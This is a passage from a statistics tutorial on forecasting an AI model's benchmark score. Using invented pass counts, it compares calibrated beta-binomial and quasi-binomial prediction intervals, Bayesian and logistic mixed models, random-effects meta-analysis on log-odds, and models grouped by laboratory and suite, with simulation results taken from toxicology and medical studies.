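6. Find the share of histories in which the eleventh count is at or above the lower limit.
7. Raise or lower $q_l$ until that share is within 0.1 percentage points of 97.5%.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 for the upper limit, with its own multiplier $q_u$.
9. Put both multipliers into the formula with the original estimates from step 1.

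Step 4 accounts for uncertainty about the spread. In some histories the ten models happen to be similar, so the estimated standard error is too small and the eleventh count often falls outside the interval. The search raises the multiplier to compensate. If the counts were exactly normal, the quasi-binomial version would give the t value of 2.26.

The same search corrects for the beta-binomial formula's standard errors, which are all too large. They make the eleventh count fall inside the interval too often, so the search lowers the multiplier. In the running example, the multiplier would need to be about 1.7 on average, since 1.7 × 24.7 is close to 2.26 × 18.9. With very many past models, it would settle near 1.44.

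Calibrating the limits separately accounts for skewness. An older version of the algorithm, still available in the package, uses one multiplier for both limits, so it can reach 95% coverage overall even when results fall outside one limit far more often than the other. The fitted distribution for the invented scores has a slightly longer tail towards low scores because its average is above 50%. A rough calculation from its skewness suggests that calibration would move both limits down by about two passes, to near 79 and 165. This change is small, so an evaluator with a mean near 50% or 60% and equal suite sizes can reasonably use the t-based interval instead.

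The package computes this interval with `beta_bin_pi`, and `quasi_bin_pi` does the same for a constant overdispersion factor. Both need a table of passes and failures and the new model's number of items. In the source code, *Prediction intervals for beta-binomial data*, the program sets $\rho$ to 0.00001 and prints a warning if the estimate is zero or negative. It stops if the past models failed every item or passed every item.

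Menssen and Rathjens justify the floor on $\rho$ on biological grounds, since a tumour in one rat is unlikely to reduce the chance of tumours in the other rats of its group. The argument is weaker for benchmarks, because similar models' counts can vary less than binomial counts when the models share items of unequal difficulty. The floor then makes the interval wider than necessary, which for most uses is safer than making it too narrow.

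### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis can also produce the interval. The analyst first gives each unknown parameter a prior, which is a distribution of its plausible values before seeing the data. A program then draws thousands of parameter values, each in proportion to how well it agrees with the prior and the scores together. It simulates one future score from each draw, and the middle 95% of those scores is the prediction interval. Because the parameters vary from draw to draw, the interval accounts for error in the estimated mean and spread without a separate term.

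Menssen and Rathjens tried this with two models. One is the beta-binomial model, written with a mean $\mu$ and a precision $\kappa = a+b$. For each draw of $\mu$ and $\kappa$, the program draws a new true rate from Beta$(\mu\kappa, (1-\mu)\kappa)$ and then a count from the binomial distribution with that rate.

The other is a logistic mixed model, which places the differences between groups on the log-odds scale:

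$$\ln\frac{\pi_j}{1-\pi_j} = \nu + \beta_j, \qquad \beta_j \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\nu$ is the overall level, $\beta_j$ is AI model $j$'s departure from it, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those departures. On the invented scores, one draw might have $\nu = 0.49$ and $\sigma = 0.35$. The program then draws the new model's departure, say −0.40, which gives log-odds of 0.09 and a true pass rate of about 52%. It then simulates 200 items at that rate and might record 101 passes. With 5,000 draws, the interval's limits cut off the lowest 125 and highest 125 simulated scores. The t-based interval from meta-analysis is also usually computed on the log-odds scale.

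Any log-odds value converts to a rate between 0 and 1, so the simulated rates always stay in that range. The mixed model is also easier to extend with further layers of grouping, which is the main reason Menssen and Rathjens call it promising for more complex designs.

### How the methods performed in simulations

Menssen and Rathjens used the simulations introduced earlier to compare all these intervals and the rules of thumb that toxicologists commonly use. They simulated 5,000 data sets for each combination of event rate, overdispersion and number of past groups (5, 10, 20 or 100). The set modelled on cell cultures had 72 combinations and the set modelled on mice had 96.

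None of the rules of thumb worked reliably. The control chart had poor coverage, as already described. The coverage of the historical range, from the lowest past score to the highest, depends on the number of past scores. With ten past scores, if all eleven scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks. It therefore has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range, which gives 82% coverage. Coverage is 67% with five past scores and reaches 95% only with 39. With 100 it is 98%, and in the simulations the range of that many groups covered practically every new observation.

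The mean plus or minus two standard deviations gives an interval of about 88 to 160 on the invented scores. This method ignores the error in both the mean and the standard deviation, so its coverage is about 91% for ten normally distributed counts, and it needs at least 20 past groups to come close to 95%. In the simulations with mice, its coverage fell to about 85% when there were few groups or the distribution was strongly skewed. With skewed distributions, nearly all the values outside the interval also fell on the same side.

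The calibrated intervals had coverage closest to 95% in most settings. For event rates of at least 20%, dispersion factors of 1.5 or 3, and at least ten past groups of mice, both calibrated versions had coverage close to 95%, and the logistic mixed model's intervals were slightly too wide. With almost no overdispersion, the beta-binomial version was the most accurate, while the quasi-binomial and mixed-model intervals were again too wide. The mixed model's intervals are too wide because it assumes that groups differ, so its estimate of $\sigma$ is above zero even for identical groups.

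The simulated event rates, which went up to 50%, cover the running example because its pass rate of 62% is a failure rate of 38%. Swapping passes and failures only changes each endpoint of the interval to 100% minus its value.

For the calibrated intervals, five past groups were enough when each contained 18,000 cells, but about ten were needed when each contained 50 mice. Menssen and Rathjens explain that a large group's observed rate is close to its true rate, so a few large groups give a usable estimate of how much the rates vary. In small groups, chance makes part of that variation hard to detect, and the estimates of $\varphi$ and $\rho$ tend to be too low.

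With five groups of mice, the calibrated quasi-binomial interval was somewhat too wide and the calibrated beta-binomial interval somewhat too narrow, most clearly at a dispersion factor of 5. Menssen and Rathjens attribute this to the estimate of $\rho$, which varies more from data set to data set than the estimate of $\varphi$. The oversized term in the beta-binomial formula may add to the problem because it makes the width depend more on $\hat\rho$. The quasi-binomial version is therefore the more cautious choice for fewer than ten models tested on equal numbers of items.

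The Bayesian beta-binomial model performed worst of the four proposed methods. In the cell-culture simulations, its intervals were too wide without overdispersion and usually too narrow with it, and they reached 95% coverage only with 100 past groups. At the highest overdispersion with 100 groups, the fitting program often failed to converge on stable parameter values. In the mouse simulations, it failed to converge in almost every setting, and Menssen and Rathjens discarded the results.

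The prior for $\kappa$ is at least part of the cause. Menssen and Rathjens used the same prior throughout, a gamma distribution with a mean of 40,000, which corresponds to groups that hardly differ. The ten invented scores give an estimate of about 33 for $\kappa$, and this prior assigns values that low a probability of less than 1 in 500,000. An evaluator who prefers this method has to choose a prior that suits the benchmark, and should check that the limits barely change under another reasonable prior. Menssen and Rathjens doubt that most toxicologists have the training for this, and recommend the calibrated intervals or the mixed model instead.

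The good results for the calibrated intervals depend on favourable conditions. Both the simulated data and the bootstrap samples came from beta-binomial distributions, so the simulations don't show how the method would do if a list of past models mixed small and large ones, with scores in two separate groups. The simulations also drew past and future groups from one distribution, a condition real histories may not meet. Menssen, Dammann and colleagues call this exchangeability assumption "strong, but necessary".

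Budig, Schaarschmidt and Menssen (2026), in *Prediction intervals for overdispersed multinomial data with application to historical controls*, warn that older and less relevant studies can inflate the estimated dispersion factor and make the interval needlessly wide. The factor of 6.9 in the running example is probably inflated too, because part of the spread comes from the rise in scores over time.

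### A check on real mouse data

Menssen and Rathjens also applied seven methods to real data, the deaths of male mice in the untreated control groups of ten long-term studies by the US National Toxicology Program. Each group had 50 mice, of which between 10 and 21 died, with a mean of 13.8 (27.6%). The sample variance is 13.07 and the binomial variance is 9.99, so the dispersion factor is 1.31, and the routine described above gives $\hat\rho = 0.0062$.

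| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit | Deaths inside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical range | 10 | 21 | 10–21 |
| Control chart (np-chart) | 7.47 | 20.12 | 8–20 |
| Mean ± 2 standard deviations | 6.57 | 21.03 | 7–21 |
| Calibrated beta-binomial | 6.33 | 22.24 | 7–22 |
| Calibrated quasi-binomial | 5.77 | 22.71 | 6–22 |
| Bayesian beta-binomial | 7 | 21.03 | 7–21 |
| Bayesian logistic mixed model | 6 | 23 | 6–23 |

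The order of the widths agrees with the simulations. The historical range is the narrowest, followed by the control chart's interval, which excludes the group with 21 deaths. The mixed model gives the widest interval. Menssen and Rathjens had to change the prior for $\kappa$ to one with a mean of 400 to make the Bayesian beta-binomial model converge.

The limits also show the calibration at work. Without it, the quasi-binomial formula gives 6.37 to 21.23 and the beta-binomial one 5.69 to 21.91. Dividing the distance from the mean to each calibrated limit by the standard error gives the multipliers that the search must have found:

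| Version | Standard error | Lower multiplier | Upper multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-binomial | 3.79 | 2.12 | 2.35 |
| Beta-binomial | 4.14 | 1.80 | 2.04 |

In both versions the upper multiplier is larger than the lower one, because a distribution with a mean of 27.6% has its longer tail towards high counts. The beta-binomial multipliers are about 0.3 smaller than the quasi-binomial ones, which offsets the larger standard error. The lower beta-binomial multiplier is below 1.96, so calibration moved that limit closer to the mean.

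The mouse example is a mild test of methods for overdispersed data. Ten groups with the same true death rate would produce a dispersion factor of 1.31 or more in between a fifth and a quarter of data sets, so the mouse groups may not differ at all. All seven upper limits lie within three deaths of each other. The choice of method matters much more for the invented benchmark scores, where the factor is 6.9. There, the two-deviation control chart would flag scores above 137, while the t-based interval extends to 167.

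### Scores near 0% and 100%

Most models pass few items on a very hard benchmark, so a two-sided interval no longer makes sense. Suppose the average pass rate on another 200-item suite were 2%, with $\rho = 0.03$. The average count would be 4 passes, and about 28% of models would pass no items. The standard deviation would be 5.2 passes, so a symmetrical interval would run from about −6 to 14.

The interval still has the intended 95% coverage, but all the misses are high scores because no model can score below the lower limit. About 5% of models would exceed 14 passes, twice the share that a 95% interval should leave above its upper limit. An evaluator who treats such scores as warnings would get twice as many false alarms as intended.

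Calibration raises the upper limit to the correct value, which is 19 passes if the parameters are known exactly. It can't usefully adjust the lower limit, because no model can score below 0 and a limit of 1 would exclude the more than 2.5% of models that score zero. Menssen and Rathjens found this in simulations with event rates of 1%, where every 95% interval was in practice a 97.5% upper limit. They consider this a feature of the distribution that no method could avoid, and suggest computing a one-sided limit instead when the data contain many zeros.

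In the example, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 15 passes. A two-sided interval would have raised that limit to 19 by assigning half of the permitted error to low scores that can't occur. In *predint*, the evaluator requests an upper limit with `alternative = "upper"`. For a nearly solved benchmark, where most models score close to 100%, the useful forecast is a lower limit, which the evaluator requests with `"lower"`.

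The problem depends on more than the average, because a distribution near the boundary also becomes more skewed as overdispersion grows or the suite gets shorter. In simulations with an event rate of 10% and 50 mice per group, the lower limits became more conservative as the dispersion factor rose. A quick check for this problem on a benchmark is whether the calculated lower limit is at or below zero, or whether several past models have scored zero.

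If all past models scored zero, the data contain no information about how much the models vary. In their simulations, Menssen and Rathjens handled such data sets by changing the first group's count from 0 to 0.5 so that the formulas could still produce a number, but the resulting limit depends on the choice of 0.5. `beta_bin_pi` does not compute an interval in this case, which is more sensible for a real forecast.

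### Outcomes with more than two grades

Some benchmarks grade answers in more than two categories, such as full, partial and no credit. Budig and colleagues extend the calibrated intervals to such data. In their simulations, they replace the beta distribution with the Dirichlet distribution, its generalization to several categories, so each group has its own set of category probabilities.

The forecast is now a set of intervals, one for each grade, and all of them should hold at once. With three separate 95% intervals, at least one would miss too often. The marginal calibration version therefore divides the permitted error among the limits. Three grades have six limits, and the search adjusts each one until the result falls beyond it in about 0.8% of the artificial histories.

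Budig and colleagues simulated 5 to 100 past groups of 10 to 500 units, with three, five or ten categories. Intervals based on the normal distribution were consistently too narrow. Marginal calibration and a related rank-based method usually had coverage at or slightly above 95%, and their misses were split fairly evenly between high and low counts.

Rare grades benefit most from the better methods. In historical data on lung findings in female rats, an average of 0.54 animals out of 30 had a moderate finding. The upper limit was 2.6 animals with the simplest normal-theory interval and 6.6 with marginal calibration. But even the better methods' coverage could fall to about 75% when data were very sparse, with ten categories, only ten units per group and five or ten past groups. An evaluator with a short suite and many grades would do better to merge the rare ones before computing the intervals.

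## Computing an interval with random-effects meta-analysis

Meta-analysis is a second way to predict the eleventh model's result. A medical reviewer who pools ten trials has an estimate and a standard error from each. An evaluator can treat ten AI models the same way, with each model as one study. The standard formula predicts the new model's true pass rate, so predicting its observed score requires one more term.

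### From pass rates to log-odds

The usual method assumes that the true values follow a normal distribution, which has no limits, but pass rates must lie between 0 and 1. Analysts therefore convert pass rates to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a medical review of how often patients have breathing difficulties, also pooled its proportions as log-odds because most were below 0.2 or above 0.8.

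For a model $j$ with $x_j$ passes on $n_j$ items, the log-odds and their sampling variance are

$$y_j = \ln\frac{x_j}{n_j-x_j}, \qquad v_j = \frac{1}{x_j}+\frac{1}{n_j-x_j}.$$

The formula for $v_j$ follows from the binomial variance. A pass rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and a small change in $p$ moves the log-odds by $1/[p(1-p)]$ times as much. Multiplying the variance by the square of that factor gives $1/[np(1-p)]$, which is $v_j$ when $p$ is the observed rate.

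| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 104 | 96 | 118 | 110 | 126 | 121 | 142 | 131 | 137 | 155 |
| Log-odds | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1.24 |
| Variance | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.029 |

The normal random-effects model has two levels:

$$y_j \sim N(\theta_j, v_j), \qquad \theta_j \sim N(\mu, \tau^2).$$

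Here $\theta_j$ is model $j$'s true log-odds of passing, $\mu$ is the average of the $\theta_j$, and $\tau^2$ is the between-model variance. The analysis treats the $v_j$ as known and estimates only $\mu$ and $\tau^2$.

### Estimating the between-model variance

The oldest common estimator, by DerSimonian and Laird, compares the observed scatter with the scatter that sampling error alone would produce. With weights $w_j = 1/v_j$ and the weighted mean $\bar y$, it computes

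$$Q = \sum_j w_j(y_j-\bar y)^2, \qquad \hat\tau^2_{DL} = \max\left[0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_j - \sum w_j^2/\sum w_j}\right].$$

If the ten models had the same true rate, $Q$ would be about 9. The invented scores give $Q = 60.4$ and a denominator of 410.4, so $\hat\tau^2 = 0.125$ and $\hat\tau = 0.354$.

Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, instead looks for the variance that best fits the normal model, with an allowance for having estimated the mean from the same data. It has to be solved by repetition, because $\hat\tau^2$ appears on both sides of the equation:

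$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{\sum_j w_j^2\left[(y_j-\hat\mu)^2 + 1/\sum_l w_l - v_j\right]}{\sum_j w_j^2}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{v_j+\hat\tau^2}.$$

For the invented scores, this converges to $\hat\tau^2 = 0.1325$, or $\hat\tau = 0.364$. A third estimator, by Paule and Mandel, chooses the $\tau^2$ at which the scatter under the new weights equals $k-1$, and gives $\hat\tau = 0.366$.

The three estimates agree here but can differ on other data. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, reanalysed the ten hypothetical blood-pressure trials described earlier and obtained a $\hat\tau^2$ of 0.023 with DerSimonian and Laird's method and 0.070 with REML. Veroniki and McKenzie (2024), in *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan*, show a similar gap in a review of acupuncture (1.43 against 2.82) and warn that DerSimonian and Laird's method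 often gives too low a value, especially with few studies.

Any estimate of $\tau$ from ten models is rough. The Q-profile method gives a confidence interval containing the values of $\tau$ that are consistent with the observed scatter, which for the invented scores is about 0.23 to 0.71. If $\tau$ were 0.23, 95% of models would have true pass rates between about 51% and 72%, but if it were 0.71, the range would be about 29% to 87%.

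### The Higgins–Thompson–Spiegelhalter interval

With the REML weights, the average log-odds is $\hat\mu = 0.502$, which corresponds to a pass rate of 62.3%, and its standard error is $1/\sqrt{\sum w_j} = 0.124$. Higgins and colleagues combine this error with the between-model variance:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE(\hat\mu)^2} = 0.502 \pm 2.306\sqrt{0.1325+0.0155} = 0.502 \pm 0.887.$$

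The limits are −0.385 and 1.389 on the log-odds scale. Converting them back with $1/(1+e^{-y})$ gives a true pass rate between 40.5% and 80.0%. The interval extends 22 percentage points below the centre and 18 above it, because equal steps in log-odds correspond to smaller steps in the pass rate as it approaches 100%.

If $\tau^2$ were known, the multiplier would be the normal value of 1.96. Using a $t$ value instead roughly allows for having to estimate $\tau^2$, and *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls this change ad hoc. Higgins and colleagues describe $k-2$ degrees of freedom as a compromise between $k-4$ and $k-1$, which other statisticians had proposed for the related confidence interval.

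Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *Methods to calculate uncertainty in the estimated overall effect size*, prefer $k-1$ degrees of freedom. They argue that if the true values don't differ at all, the average and the next true value are the same number, so the confidence interval and the prediction interval should coincide. That requires both to use the same multiplier, and the usual $t$-based confidence intervals use $k-1$. This choice also permits an interval from two studies, where $k-2$ would be zero.

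The next table shows how much the choice changes the prediction interval for the true pass rate if the estimated mean and spread stay at their current values.

| Past models | $t$ with $k-2$ | $t$ with $k-1$ | Normal (1.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31–86% | 35–84% | 43–78% |
| 10 | 40–80% | 41–80% | 44–78% |
| 30 | 44–78% | 44–78% | 44–77% |

With ten models, the choice between $k-2$ and $k-1$ degrees of freedom moves each end of the interval by less than half a percentage point. With five, the choice matters more, but using the normal multiplier would be a much bigger mistake.

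### From a true rate to a score

The range of 40.5% to 80.0% is for the new model's true rate. To predict its score on 200 items, the evaluator has to add the noise of that test. At the average rate, the sampling variance is $1/(200 \times 0.623 \times 0.377) = 0.0213$, and the interval becomes

$$0.502 \pm 2.306\sqrt{0.1325+0.0155+0.0213} = 0.502 \pm 0.949,$$

or 39.0% to 81.0%. That is about 78 to 162 passes. A simulation that draws a true rate first and then a count should give limits within about a pass of these.

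The correction is small here because 200 items measure a model fairly well. On a 50-item test, the noise variance is four times as large, and the interval for the score is 35% to 83%. The true-rate interval would contain about 94% of observed scores on the 200-item test, but only about 90% on the 50-item test.

These calculations assume binomial noise. When all the models take the same items and the items differ in difficulty, the actual noise is smaller, as in the two-block example. If the noise were half as large, more of the observed scatter would count as real differences between models. The true-rate interval would widen slightly, to about 40% to 81%, while the interval for a score on the same 200 items would hardly change.

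### How often the interval succeeds

Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, tested the interval by simulation. For each setting they generated 10,000 data sets of 3 to 100 studies from the normal model, fitted each by REML, and checked whether the interval contained one new true effect. They varied the ratio of $\tau^2$ to the average sampling variance. When all studies were of similar size, the standard interval had the following coverage:

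| $\tau^2$ / sampling variance | 3 studies | 5 | 7 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 92.8% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 95.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 93.9% | 91.5% |

The very high coverage with three studies comes from the $t$ multiplier, which is 12.7 with one degree of freedom. With five or more studies, the interval works well only when real differences are much larger than sampling error. Mixing large and small studies made coverage less predictable, and changing the degrees of freedom to $k-3$ did not reliably help.

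For the ten invented models the ratio is about 6, so the formula should do reasonably well. But the ratio depends on the length of the suite. It would be about 1.5 if the same models had taken only 50 items, and about 1 if they had taken 32. Coverage with ten studies was 88% at a ratio of about 1.

Nagashima and colleagues blame the poor coverage on inserting a single estimate of $\tau^2$ as if it were the true value. Their alternative draws many values of $\tau^2$ from a confidence distribution, which shows how strongly the data support each possible value. In outline, the program:

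1. draws a value of $\tau^2$ from this distribution and sets it to zero if it is negative;
2. recomputes the weights and the mean with that value;
3. adds a random normal departure with variance $\tau^2$, for the new study, and a random error for the mean;
4. repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results.

In simulations modelled on medical trials, with 25,000 data sets per setting, the standard interval's coverage was roughly 90%. The new method stayed close to 95%, and its lowest coverage was 93.6%, for three studies that hardly differed. Its intervals are wider, though. For the blood-pressure trials, the interval grew from −0.76 to 0.09 to −0.88 to 0.23. For the invented benchmark scores, the two methods' limits differ by less than half a percentage point by a rough calculation, because sampling error is a small part of the scatter.

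Later methods refine the same idea. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) reports that its method typically reaches 95% coverage with more than three studies and also reflects skewness in the estimates. The method in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) matches or improves on the coverage of Nagashima's method, usually with only slightly wider intervals.

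### What an average of 95% can hide

All these figures are averages over many data sets, but an evaluator has only one. Matrai and colleagues therefore computed, for each simulated data set, the share of the true-effects distribution that its interval contained. In one setting with large real differences and five studies, about 60% of the bootstrap intervals contained more than 99% of the distribution. A few intervals that contained only 20% to 60% of it brought the average down to 95%.

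The worst intervals often occur when $\tau^2$ is estimated as zero. Suppose thirty models are tested on a 200-item suite and their true rates have a standard deviation of only 2.4 percentage points, less than a third of the figure for the ten invented models. Sampling error is then larger than the real differences, and in some data sets the scores will vary no more than they would by chance. The formula then reduces to a confidence interval for the mean, about 1.3 points either side, which contains only about 40% of the true rates. Matrai and colleagues' simulations with thirty studies and similarly small differences show a cluster of intervals with about this coverage.

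They advise against reporting a prediction interval from fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 when sampling error accounts for more than half of the variation. An evaluator who can't wait for that many models could instead compute a tolerance interval, which should contain at least a chosen share of the distribution with a chosen confidence. For the ten invented models, an interval that contains at least 95% of future scores with 95% confidence runs from about 60 to 173 passes. Few evaluators would find that range useful for planning, but it suits cases where a false alarm would have serious consequences.

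### What Cochrane's software does

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, changed the methods in its RevMan software in 2024. According to *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in Cochrane's handbook, RevMan now estimates $\tau^2$ by REML unless the user chooses DerSimonian and Laird's method. The prediction interval is optional, and its multiplier depends on which confidence interval the user chooses. RevMan uses $t$ with $k-1$ degrees of freedom for the Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman method, which rescales the standard error by the observed scatter, and the normal value for the older Wald method.

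The Wald method is still the default in RevMan, although the software prompts the user to switch when there are more than two studies and the estimated $\tau^2$ is above zero. An evaluator who ignores the prompt would get an interval of 44% to 78% for the invented models instead of 41% to 80%. RevMan accepts estimates with their standard errors directly, so it can analyse log-odds from benchmarks, but the user has to add the new test's noise by hand.

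### Where the normal approximation fails

The log-odds are minus infinity for a model that passes no items and plus infinity for one that passes every item. The usual fix is a continuity correction, which adds 0.5 to both the passes and the failures. This treats zero out of 200 as a pass rate of about 0.25%, but zero out of 50 as about 1%, so the model tested on 50 items appears four times as good. Adding 0.1 instead of 0.5 would give different values, and we can't use the data to choose between them.

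Low scores bias the pooled rate upwards even when none of them is zero, because the sampling variance depends on the score itself. Suppose two models each have a true rate of 2% on a 200-item benchmark, but by chance one passes one item and the other passes seven. Together they pass 8 of 400 items, or 2%. On the log-odds scale, the variance is 1.005 for the first model and 0.148 for the second. If the estimate of $\tau^2$ is zero, the second model gets almost seven times the weight and the pooled rate is 2.7%. Averages near 100% are biased downwards for the same reason. Veroniki and McKenzie warn that both REML and the older estimator also tend to underestimate $\tau^2$ when events are rare.

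The assumption of normal true values is harder to check. Ten models are too few to tell whether the log-odds follow a normal distribution or form two groups, such as small and large models. Matrai and colleagues found that average coverage was much the same when they simulated skewed or two-peaked distributions, which suggests that moderate departures from normality have little effect on it. Dropping the assumption altogether makes the interval much wider. Higgins and colleagues point out that Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, needs 4.47 standard deviations either side of the mean to guarantee 95% coverage. For the invented models, that would give a range of 25% to 89%, even if $\mu$ and $\tau$ were known exactly.

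### Keeping the counts

Most of these problems come from replacing a count with an estimate and a variance. Higgins and colleagues recommend modelling the counts directly when they are available. The logistic mixed model from the previous section does this, while keeping the normal distribution for the true log-odds. A score of zero now needs no correction, because a binomial count of zero has an ordinary probability at any true rate below 100%. The likelihood of the data averages the binomial probability of each count over all possible values of $\theta_j$:

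$$L(\mu,\tau) = \prod_j \int \text{Bin}(x_j \mid n_j, \pi(\theta))\; N(\theta \mid \mu, \tau^2)\, d\theta.$$

Here $\pi(\theta)$ is the pass rate that corresponds to log-odds of $\theta$. Scores simulated from the fitted model already include the new test's noise.

The mixed model still assumes normally distributed log-odds and still needs enough AI models to estimate $\tau$. Ordinary maximum likelihood does not correct for having estimated the mean, so its $\hat\tau$ tends to be too small. For the log-odds of the ten invented models, it gives 0.34, compared with 0.364 from REML. A prediction interval that uses this estimate without allowing for its error will be too narrow.

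A Bayesian fit allows for that error but depends on the prior for $\tau$. In *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, Hamaguchi, Noma and colleagues (2019) tested 11 priors meant to carry little information, using the normal model and 10,000 data sets per setting. None gave accurate coverage with fewer than ten studies. A flat prior on $\tau$ made the intervals too wide with seven studies, but coverage was close to 95% with 15 studies when $\tau^2$ was at least 0.10. A flat prior is therefore a reasonable starting point for a benchmark like the invented one, where the estimated $\tau^2$ is 0.13.

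### Choosing a method for 5, 10 or 30 models

With five earlier models, the calibrated count intervals from the previous section are the better choice because they include the new test's noise and need neither a continuity correction nor a prior. If all the models took the same number of items, the quasi-binomial version is the more cautious of the two. The log-odds interval with $k-2$ degrees of freedom is a useful check. If it differs from the count interval by more than a few points, the evaluator should plan for the wider one, since five scores are too few to tell which is right.

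With ten models on a suite of 200 items or more, and scores well away from 0% and 100%, the log-odds and beta-binomial methods give similar intervals. For the invented data, the log-odds interval is 78 to 162 passes and the calibrated beta-binomial interval is about 79 to 165. The log-odds method then suits an evaluator who wants the model's underlying pass rate, and the beta-binomial method suits one who wants to know whether the next reported score is unusual. On a short suite, or where several models scored zero, the beta-binomial method is safer for both purposes.

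With results from thirty AI models, the binomial mixed model becomes the best default. That is enough data to estimate $\tau$ fairly well and to see from a plot whether the log-odds fall into separate groups. Unlike the simple beta-binomial model, the mixed model can also include information about each AI model, such as which laboratory built it.

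## Intervals when scores are grouped by suite and laboratory

AI models from the same laboratory share training data and methods, so their scores may be more alike than those of unrelated models. A mixed model with one random effect doesn't account for this, so it treats ten AI models from two laboratories the same as ten from ten laboratories. Evaluators also often have results from several suites, which they need to predict a score on a new suite. The mixed model can include both laboratory and suite as extra random effects.

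### Crossed and nested effects

Let $\pi_{ms}$ be model $m$'s true pass rate on suite $s$. On the log-odds scale,

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{ms}}{1-\pi_{ms}} = \mu + a_{\ell(m)} + b_m + c_s + d_{ms}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_{\ell(m)}$ is the effect of the lab that built the model, $b_m$ is the model's departure from its lab's level, $c_s$ is the effect of the suite's difficulty, and $d_{ms}$ is the model's particular strength or weakness on that suite. Each effect follows a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation.

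Models are nested in labs, because each comes from only one lab. Models and suites are crossed, because any model can take any suite. A hard suite lowers the score of every model that takes it.

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.20 for labs, 0.30 for models within a lab, 0.80 for suites and 0.25 for the model-by-suite effect, around a mean of 62%. These figures can't be estimated from the ten scores used so far, because those scores come from a single suite, on which the lab, model and model-by-suite effects merge into one between-model variance. The invented values for those three effects combine to a standard deviation of 0.44, which is compatible with the estimate of 0.36 from the ten scores (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.71).

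An effect adds variance to the forecast only if it belongs to something new. For a new lab's model on a known suite, the variance is $0.20^2+0.30^2+0.25^2 = 0.1925$. The log-odds of 62% are 0.49, so the 95% range is

$$0.49 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.1925} = 0.49 \pm 0.86,$$

which converts to a pass rate between about 41% and 79%. The other targets need different sums:

| Target | Lab | Model | Suite | Model-by-suite | Total variance | 95% range |
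|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, known lab, known suite | – | 0.09 | – | 0.0625 | 0.1525 | 43–78% |
| New model, new lab, known suite | 0.04 | 0.09 | – | 0.0625 | 0.1925 | 41–79% |
| Already tested model, new suite | – | – | 0.64 | 0.0625 | 0.7025 | 24–89% |
| New model, known lab, new suite | – | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.0625 | 0.7925 | 22–90% |
| New model, new lab, new suite | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.0625 | 0.8325 | 21–91% |

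These ranges are for true pass rates, and they hold only if the evaluator knows the mean, the standard deviations and the effects of the known groups exactly. Sampling error on a 200-item test would widen the second range to about 40% to 80%.

Knowing the lab narrows the range by only a few points, because variances add and the lab contributes a small share of the total. It helps mainly by centring the range more accurately. If the lab's models usually score 0.20 above average on the log-odds scale, the range moves from 43–78% to 48–81%.

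The suite matters far more in this example, and an evaluator can learn about a new suite with little effort by running an old model on it. If the evaluator already knows the old model's general level well, they can use its result on 200 items to estimate the new suite's difficulty, with an error variance of about 0.084 from the model-by-suite effect and luck. This narrows the range for a new lab's model from 21–91% to about 37–82%. Running ten old models instead of one would narrow it to about 40–80%.

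This works only if the suites that are hard for one model are mostly hard for others too. If the suite and model-by-suite standard deviations were swapped, the range would be 21–91% even with the old model's result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that the interaction between model and benchmark was the largest source of random variance across its four safety benchmarks, so evaluators should check how large this interaction is before relying on old models' results.

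### Many suites, few laboratories

The standard deviation for labs is usually the hardest of the four to estimate. Suppose five labs built the ten invented models, each releasing one of the first five and one of the last five:

| Lab | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1, 6 | 2, 7 | 3, 8 | 4, 9 | 5, 10 |
| Passes | 104, 121 | 96, 142 | 118, 131 | 110, 137 | 126, 155 |
| Mean | 112.5 | 119 | 124.5 | 123.5 | 140.5 |

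The mean square between labs is 215 and the mean square within labs is 414. The usual estimate of the lab variance is half the difference, which is negative, so most software would set it to zero. A zero estimate is poor evidence that the labs are alike, because the 95% confidence interval for the lab variance runs from zero to nearly twice the variance between models from the same lab. Part of the spread within labs comes from time, since every lab's second model came later than its first.

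More models per lab help only to a point. Suppose each of five labs has four models on one suite, and the lab averages have a standard deviation of 0.29 on the log-odds scale. The invented values would produce about that much, with a variance of 0.04 from differences between labs and 0.043 from differences between models and chance variation in their scores, after averaging over four models. A 95% confidence interval for the true lab standard deviation then runs from zero to about 0.80. The prediction interval for a new lab's model is 43–78% if the true lab standard deviation is zero and 22–90% if it is 0.80.

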